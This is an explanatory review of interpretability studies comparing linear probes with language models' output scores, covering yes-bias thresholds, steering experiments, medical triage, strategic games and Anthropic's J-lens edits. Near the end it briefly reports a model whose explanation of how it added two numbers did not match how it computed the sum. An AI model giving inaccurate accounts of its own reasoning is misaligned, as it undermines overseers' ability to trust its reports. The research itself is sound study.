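The logit margin is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. When the model must choose between these two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is positive. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin, without any training, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information the probe could decode had reached the output scores.

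The answers were wrong because every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer changes. For example, if a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one had a margin of 2.4, the model would rank them correctly but answer YES to both.

The researchers corrected this with a single number, a new threshold. They chose it using 29 structures, applied it to the remaining one, and again repeated this for all 30. The threshold was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well. This requires no labels but assumes that half the conclusions are valid.

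A threshold can't be much more than 81% accurate, because the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap. Their averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would lie halfway between the averages, 0.86 standard deviations from each, and about 80.5% of each curve would be on the correct side. Under the same assumption, the AUROC would be 0.888, almost exactly the measured value.

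Researchers already knew that language models favour some answers regardless of the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt for judging whether reviews were positive. The model chose "positive" too often, but it was right 94% of the time when the researchers counted an answer as "positive" only if its probability was at least 0.68, instead of 0.50. They estimated such biases by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A".

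This method raised accuracy on the logic problems to only 55.9%, and the estimated bias varied widely with the choice of meaningless input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests one reason. If "N/A" replaces both texts in a question about whether one follows from the other, the model may predict that it does, because the two texts are the same.

The size of the bias depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Some of this correlation is inevitable, since a model whose margins all have the same sign gives the same answer every time. But the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so the prompts mostly shifted the margins and had less effect on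 how well the margins ranked the conclusions.

A new threshold didn't help when the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. With one order of the options, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. Correcting this would require changing the margin's sign.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested leaned towards "no" in English, whether or not that meant disagreeing. Qwen3-0.6B leans towards yes, but training on human preferences doesn't seem to have created that bias, because the version from before that training also answered YES almost every time.

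### Worked examples and larger models

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. On the 1,120 problems in this comparison, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The examples changed the order of the margins somewhat (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), but they barely improved the model's ability to separate valid from invalid conclusions, as the AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

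Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. A new threshold on the original margins could not have raised it that far, so the written reasoning probably added new computation.

The bias disappeared in the larger Qwen3 models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice of YES or NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
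| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in free responses because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as wrong. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01 in the larger models. For the 4B model, the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 problems that the model got wrong. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 problems that the model got right.

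### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guessing, and they compare the probe's AUROC with the margin's to tell them apart:

| Situation | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to internal states |
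| Absent | Low | Equally low | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems. The probe's lead of 0.076 suggests that a small part of the information is also concealed.

As the XOR example showed, a low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Even if it is absent from these states, the model might find the answer by working through the problem in writing.

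The researchers tested the method on mazes in which an ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two up. The model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another maze with the same number of moves, so the stated positions alone gave no clue to whether they were correct, and a probe given only those positions scored exactly 0.500. The model again answered YES every time. For mazes with four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, which suggests the model hadn't worked out the endpoint.

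For mazes with two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's lead over guessing was 43% of the probe's lead, compared with 83% on the logic problems. Villuri and colleagues describe the maze result as a smaller version of the logic result, but in the mazes the margin lacked more of the information that the probe decoded. Their conclusion that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores therefore doesn't hold for every task, even in the same model.

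*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a case with more natural text where a new threshold would not help. Researchers trained probes to find claims that the source material didn't support, using models that were reading text written by other models. One 3-billion-parameter model almost never answered yes when asked directly about such claims. On texts that described structured data, its output score ranked cases worse than chance (0.421), while probes scored between 0.861 and 0.880. Although this gap resembles concealment, the probes had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not.

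*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) finds that information about the right answer and information about the answer the model will choose are in different parts of the residual stream. Aligning the two during a run made the model's choices agree better with the answers that probes decoded. Villuri and colleagues ask how much of that improvement could be achieved with the output scores alone.

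To distinguish miscalibration from concealment, researchers need an output score for the same question the probe answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems. Probes detected them with an AUROC above 0.98, while measures of the model's uncertainty as it continued the calculation reached at most 0.70. But a model can be certain about its next step whether or not an earlier number is wrong. For a closer comparison, researchers could ask the model whether the earlier work contains an error and use the margin between yes and no as the score.

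### Answers in the model's own words

Many probing studies let a model write an answer freely and then train a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues started with this design but abandoned it. They asked models to write the conclusions themselves and compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete.

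When correctness was judged by matching keywords, the simple classifier scored 0.870 on new structures and the probe scored 0.856. When two advanced language models judged correctness more carefully, the classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model. The models being tested often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see in the text.

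The labels were also unreliable. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the stricter judges accepted only 5.5%. Because keyword matches depend partly on the visible form of an answer, a probe can predict them by detecting that form. Testing on new structures doesn't reveal this, because the labels there have the same flaw.

This criticism applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' study, which compared short answers to the same question, because a wrong but plausible company name is harder to spot than an unfinished sentence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that internal states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but could still separate two answers to the same question. Still, a study of free responses needs to compare its probe with a classifier that sees only the text.

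### When the answer is wrong but the scores are not

The model that always picks class zero, the example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, shows in numbers how misleading a comparison between a probe and a model's answer can be. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final state is simply Z. The output map gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of Z − 2:

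| Right answer | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the final state is always right. The output map still preserves the information needed to answer correctly, because the logit for 1 is −1 exactly when the right answer is 1. Someone who saw only the logits could also be right every time by applying a threshold of −1.5 to the logit for 1.

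Testing the probe only on the model's errors makes the comparison even less informative here. The right answer is 1 for every error, so a probe that ignored the model and always output 1 would score perfectly.

To find out whether the output map loses information about the answer, researchers would need to compare the best possible predictions of the answer from the final state with those from the logits. By the data-processing inequality, the predictions from the logits can't be better. If they are equally good, the logits contain all the information the state had about the answer.

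The paper tried this comparison on a task from *Legible Failures*, an earlier study by the same group (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). There, each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and then asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were new in every trial, so the model couldn't know them from training. The right answer was always a single token.

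Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Two made too few errors to study. In the other 14, a linear probe identified the right action for an average of about 32% of the model's errors, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions in the prompt. The probe's answer tended to change correctly when the researchers changed only which noun the question asked about, so the probe was not just decoding the most recent action word.

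They then used the probe's answer to steer the model. Whenever the two disagreed, they pushed the model's state away from the average state for the model's word and towards the average state for the probe's word. In a version with six pairs, accuracy rose by 17 points on average across eight models, and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

This shows that later layers can act on the information when it is represented strongly enough. It doesn't show why the model failed without help, because the researchers used the probe to choose the target and then pushed the model towards it. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even pushing towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of errors. Another test found that the output was at least as sensitive to the relevant direction on wrong trials as on right ones, which rules out reduced sensitivity as the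 explanation.

To compare the final state with the logits, the later paper trained a decoder on each, using Pythia-1.4B and prompts with six pairs. Both decoders learned from the same labelled trials and were tested on prompts with a new wording. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, the difference in their logarithmic penalty was only 0.007 in favour of the logits, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The final-state decoder was right on 14.0% of these errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%.

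The experiment therefore found no sign that the output map had lost information, but it could easily have missed a loss. Guessing among the six actions would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder could reliably decode the answer on these errors. They had only 20 training examples for each action word. The experiment also covered only one model and one new wording, and it didn't test whether information had disappeared before the final state. In a separate set of trials, a probe on a layer chosen for its accuracy was right on 225 of the same model's 272 errors.

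The paper has somewhat better evidence from a task in which six models tracked the value of a variable in short Python programs. Probes often recovered the right value when a model got it wrong, but they did not outperform the model's own logits in any of the six.

### What the comparison can establish

When a probe beats a model's answers on new problems, and simpler classifiers don't, the internal states contain information that the answers don't reflect. The model's output scores, or logits, may still contain that information. The margin between the yes and no logits is a first check, but it ignores the other logits and uses no labelled examples. The other logits may contain more. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that the highest logits of models that process images and text could reveal image details unrelated to the question. A fairer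 test trains a decoder on the logits with the same labels as the probe. Even if the probe still does better, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

It is also unclear how often larger models are miscalibrated in this way. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes were right at least 97% of the time at every size, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

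A shifted threshold doesn't seem to explain all of these errors. Qwen2.5-7B answered yes to 70% of the questions and got half of all the questions right. The bell-curve calculation implies that, even with that bias, its accuracy would have been about 75% if its margin had separated right from wrong as well as Qwen3-0.6B's did on the logic problems. But Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels for their probe were partly confounded with the format of the question. On new questions designed to avoid such shortcuts, both the probe and the yes-or-no answers of Qwen2.5-14B were right every time, so there was no gap between them.

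The yes-or-no format may be part of the difficulty. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found that models judged sentences better when they chose between two versions than when they answered yes or no. Small models did poorly when asked directly. But for the larger Gemma 4 models, asking them to choose between two sentences was much more accurate than comparing the probabilities they gave to each sentence, so output probabilities don't always reveal more than answers do.

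Most of these experiments also rely on single-token answers, which make the margin easy to define. A longer answer can be worded in many ways, and each token affects the model's choice of the next. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites earlier findings that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model writes, especially in models that follow instructions poorly. For longer answers, a threshold on the first token may therefore correct a choice that the full response would not have followed.

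## Medical triage and strategic games: accurate decoding without better decisions

Models that triage medical cases, separating urgent from routine ones, usually reply in free text, so researchers have no single yes-or-no margin to adjust. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could correct mistakes using models' internal states instead. They collected 400 messages and case descriptions, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. A linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies caught only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Basu and colleagues describe this difference as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. The most successful of their four attempts to close it corrected only 24% of the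 missed hazards.

### The 53-point gap

The 53-point gap is an AUROC of 98.2% minus a sensitivity of 45.1%, where sensitivity is the share of hazards that the model catches. These two measures are not comparable, because a model that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100% but an AUROC of only 50%. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is (1 + sensitivity − false alarm rate)/2. Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards and flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases, so its answers have an AUROC of about 65%. The gap between the two AUROCs is about 33 points. Part of that could be a threshold failure, as in the model that always answered yes.

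The model also caught more of the hazards than the measured 45%. A program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase from a list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But in the prompt, a care coordinator was asking, so the model often recommended contacting the patient's provider, which didn't match any phrase on the list. With a better list, measured sensitivity rose to 73%, so the model had caught about 40 of the 79 hazards that the program first counted as missed.

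The probe's score has a different problem. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and the other half are real messages from a Medicaid programme. Hazards make up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a text came from. Basu and colleagues don't calculate how well, but the answer follows from their counts. Suppose a classifier scores every physician-written case 1 and every real message 0, and compare a random hazard with a random benign case:

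- The hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real with probability 132/144 × 188/256 = 0.673. The classifier ranks these pairs correctly.
- Both come from the same source with probability 132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256 = 0.305. These pairs are ties, which count half.
- In the remaining pairs, the classifier ranks the benign case higher.

The AUROC is 0.673 + 0.305/2, or about 0.83. This classifier would classify 320 of the 400 cases correctly (80%), compared with 281 (70%) for the model's replies under the original keyword list.

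The source alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.982. If that figure pools all pairs, the probe must also have ranked at least 94% of the same-source pairs correctly. But only 6% of all pairs consist of two real messages, so the probe's AUROC on real messages could be as low as 0.70 and the pooled figure could still be 0.982. Separate AUROCs for the two sources would show how well the probe ranks real messages.

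Much of what the probe detected may simply be vocabulary. It scored 0.964 at the first of 28 layers, and its scores ranged from 0.954 at layer 3 to 0.982 at layer 23, but in the addition case probes could read the total only in late layers. The triage probe used the average of the vectors at all input positions, which in early layers largely reflects which words the text contains. Basu and colleagues don't report a classifier that uses only the words or a test of selectivity.

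### Four attempts to correct the errors

One method used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The researchers adjusted the 20 concepts most closely tied to each type of hazard. Turning them off worked best, which would be unexpected if these concepts represent the hazard.

The other methods edited Qwen's states. For one of them, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in cases the model had caught. For another, which they call activation patching, they took the average state for caught hazards, subtracted the average state for missed ones, and added a multiple of the result at layer 22. Their "truthfulness separator vector" uses the same formula at layer 23, so these two methods are nearly the same. The table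 shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many caught hazards it lost:

| Method | Corrected | Lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts turned off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Sparse features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| "Patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None |
| "Patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
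| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None |

The Steerling result provides little evidence about unused knowledge. Steerling flagged 35% of hazards but also 30% of benign cases, so it barely distinguished them, and the researchers didn't probe its internal states for information missing from its answers. Its answers were also unstable. With random concepts turned off, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and only 38% of those it had previously flagged, so its new answers were almost unrelated to its earlier ones.

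Editing the sparse features didn't change any classifications, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But the edit may also have been too weak or faulty, and they don't report any edit of this kind that did change classifications.

The separator vector had a real effect at higher strengths. At strength 5 it corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while a random direction corrected 3 and lost 9. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could run a random control at strength 10. They also calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they counted changes only among hazards, so the vector may have made the model flag more benign cases too. The keyword problem also affects this result, because about half of the "missed" hazards needed no correction and the vector may partly separate two ways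 of wording the same advice.

None of the methods steered Qwen along the probe's direction. The separator vector points from missed to caught hazards, and its cosine similarity with the direction from benign to hazardous cases was only 0.50. The probe also averaged over all token positions, while the vector changed only the last one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model can't use what the probe decoded.

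### Why steering along a probe's direction may fail

The probe's own direction might not have worked better. Suppose one number in a model's state is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus some noise, and a second number contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. True and false statements differ on average only in the first number, but steering along the probe's direction also changes the second, which may affect something else.

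Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions:

w<sub>λ</sub> ∝ (Σ + λI)<sup>−1</sup>Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average states of the two classes, Σ describes how states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction corrects for noise as a good probe does, and as λ grows it approaches Δμ. The experiment compared the directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

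For truthfulness, the direction that made the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, so a good probe isn't always a poor steering vector. The weak results in the triage study can't be explained by the use of a good probe direction that steers poorly, because the separator vector was already a difference between averages.

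Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to label each one incorrectly as "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the features near the top of one ranking were also near the top of the other.

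They then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. A probe's direction can therefore include many features that help predict the truth but have little influence on the answer. Much of the change made by steering along such a direction is wasted on those features.

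The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other: 12.2% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only ones and 1.0% for random ones. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, so the answers depended on that direction to some extent. These results come from one layer of one model.

An intervention can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affected the output strongly and specifically, but removing them biased the model towards answering "False".

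A direction that a probe decodes may also carry information the model needs for other purposes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied multiple-choice medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 questions, and its accuracy barely changed. The same method could change how often the model refused requests, so it was capable of affecting behavior. Erasing the decoded direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with information the model uses to answer.

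The steering may have failed for a simpler reason. Liu's probe read the model's state after it had finished its answer. At the end of the question, before any reasoning, a probe was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu's probe may therefore have detected traces of an error the model had already made, which could not have helped the model avoid it.

According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering is also unlikely to work when information must be transformed nonlinearly before the output map can use it.

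### Playing against a predictable opponent

When steering fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the model couldn't use the information or whether they chose the wrong edit. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, avoided this problem by calculating how many points a model could have earned from the information a probe decoded.

Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B were tested in a game where two players choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the points for each combination of choices and the moves in earlier rounds. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the prompt doesn't give. A linear probe estimates this probability from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses.

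For example, suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 and 7. If the opponent plays A with probability q, action A earns 2 + 4q points on average and action B earns 7 − 4q, so A is better whenever q is above 5/8. If the probe's estimate of q is 0.75 and the true value is 0.70, the estimate still favours A, which earns 4.8 points on average. A model that chose A and B equally often would earn 4.5, so it would lose 0.3 points per round by not acting on the decoded estimate.

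Sobotka and colleagues made this comparison in 1,000 games with random payoffs. Acting on the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of them. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

We can infer little about the size of the gap from the 95%, because the model's payoff is an average weighted by the probabilities it gives to A and B. Always choosing the better action therefore earns slightly more even if the model gives that action a probability of 99%. The 34.4% is more informative. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted only the model's most likely action.

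This comparison uses only the decoded estimate, the payoffs and the opponent's true strategy. It doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't disrupt other information, and it doesn't assume that the model uses the probe's direction. It shows that the model's state contained enough information for a simple rule to choose better actions, given the payoffs in the prompt.

However, the model may not have worked out the opponent's strategy. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves estimated the strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe itself may have worked it out from the model's record of the moves. Probes clearly beat this predictor on harder quantities, such as which of two described types of opponent the model was facing, but the payoff comparison didn't use those quantities. The researchers also asked the models to estimate the opponent's strategy, which requires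 no probe. Acting on these stated estimates would also have earned more than the models' own play.

The comparison doesn't show where the decision goes wrong. The information may not reach the part of the model that produces the choice, or the model may fail to combine it with the payoffs. Steering along the direction given by the probe's weights moved the models' choices towards the intended strategy in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Sobotka and colleagues interpret this as a weak causal link between the estimate and the action, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering along another direction might have had more effect.

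Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt is a more useful test, because the model no longer has to retrieve the estimate from its internal state. This changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, so lack of access to the estimate is unlikely to be the whole problem. The models also favored particular letters. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. It favored A even when B came first in the prompt.

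Good decisions don't always require information that a probe can decode, either. In a version of the game where the two types of opponent differed in their payoffs, probes identified the type least accurately, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have based its choice directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without first identifying the type.

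The gap was smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer OpenAI model that the researchers could test only through its stated estimates. Acting on those estimates would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

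## Naming a language and counting characters: what the model can use flexibly

A model may use a piece of information for one task but not for another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it worked with a Spanish text. The model then named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that the model can report and flexibly reuse only a small part of the information it processes. Anthropic also published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

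### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose someone slightly changes the vector h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vectors at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these matrices:

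J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

The average E covers a thousand text excerpts of 128 tokens each, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's own output map W:

lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W · norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output map, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't require labels or a property chosen in advance.

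Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from the activation's effects in one prompt. Suppose that in one prompt the model must answer "A" if an animal is a spider and "B" otherwise. Strengthening the representation of "spider" raises the score for "A" in this prompt, but not in most other texts. The link to "A" therefore largely disappears from the average, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

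The average includes later positions because a model often computes information at one position and uses it at a later one. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the responses, gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later.

The logit lens is the special case in which J<sub>ℓ</sub> changes nothing, as if the remaining layers had no effect. The article *J-Space* (2026) tries both lenses on the small open model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In Claude, J-lens readings make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly predict the next token. The experiments therefore concentrate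 on the layers in between.

### The J-space and the swap

The rows of W·J<sub>ℓ</sub> are the *J-lens vectors*, one for each token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in an activation, so weighted sums of them could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The *J-space* is the set of all such sums. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that point.

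For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a sum may use only one of these vectors. The J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The point in it nearest to the activation (1, 2) is (1.32, 1.76), on the third ray, and the remainder is (−0.32, 0.24). The J-space part accounts for 97% of this activation's squared length. In Claude, the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

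To exchange one concept for another, the researchers put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix V. They compute c = V<sup>†</sup>h, the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation h, where V<sup>†</sup> is the pseudoinverse of V. Then they swap the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ(c) is c with its two entries swapped. If an activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 units of "French", the edit adds 2.5 units of "French" and subtracts 2.5 units of "Spanish". It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

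### Spanish and French

Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They gave the model several tasks that depend on the language and exchanged the true language for another at the tokens of the question. For one Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | Spanish swapped for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
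| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed to match the swap almost every time. The swap had little effect on how the model continued the passage or detected a foreign sentence. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so J-lens readings alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it.

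After the swap, the model wrote in Spanish but reported a different language. It must have had information about the language outside the two J-lens vectors, and this information was enough for writing Spanish but did not correct its answers. A model can therefore use a piece of information for one task but not for another.

The edit did leave the passage unchanged. A model that continues a text can pick up the language from the latest words, and each Spanish word it writes is another cue. The same words were available when the model had to name the language, but its answer still followed the edit, so the tasks do differ. However, part of the difference could be where the model gets its information for each task.

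### Counting characters

The second experiment made its edit at every position. When a model continues a text with a fixed line width, it needs to keep track of how many characters the line contains. The researchers gave the model eleven passages and asked it to continue the passage, to state the number of characters, or to give the first letter of that number. They also swapped the numbers from 40 to 49 for those from 60 to 69. One passage gave these results:

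| Task | Positions with numbers near the top of the J-lens | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage. Almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens when the model only had to break lines. They appeared most often when the model had to find the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that task.

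The unchanged line breaks add little to this evidence, because the J-lens contained no numbers and so there was almost nothing to swap. It is more informative that the model broke lines correctly without them, since it must have tracked the length in some form that the J-lens doesn't detect.

The model could still state the count when asked. Gurnee and colleagues think the question brings the existing count into the J-space. The model might instead count again, just as the parcel model might work out its reply from the addresses. Researchers could test this by altering the count that guides the line breaks and checking whether the stated count changes too.

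Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who responded to the paper, mention a case in which reports seem to fail without any edit. In earlier work at Anthropic, a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to how it had found the sum.

### What ordinary probes pick up

Probes can detect properties that don't show up in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for a text's programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalization, and removed the J-space part from each probe's direction. They then compared cases where a text had a property with cases where the model only had to imagine that it did. For example, they showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python.

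Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe's score by about one at most. Real examples of the property moved the probe's score by three to six standard deviations but didn't always affect the J-lens. For example, a sentence in the past tense strongly raised the probe's score for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

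The task also affects what appears in the J-lens. When the model predicted an adjective as the next word of one passage, the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. It did appear when the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next. A successful part-of-speech probe may therefore be reading information that helps the model choose words but isn't available for it to name at that moment.

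### Which part of a concept's representation affects reports

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much each part of a concept's representation contributes to what the model reports. They recorded the model's state just before it responded to the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

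They told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using edits of equal size. The table shows how often the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers:

| Direction of the swap | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
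| Remainder | 5% |

When the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder had no effect at all.

Much of this large contrast follows from how the lens works. J-lens vectors are the directions that, on average, make the model output a word. The remainder is what is left after subtracting them, so it should do little to make the model output that word.

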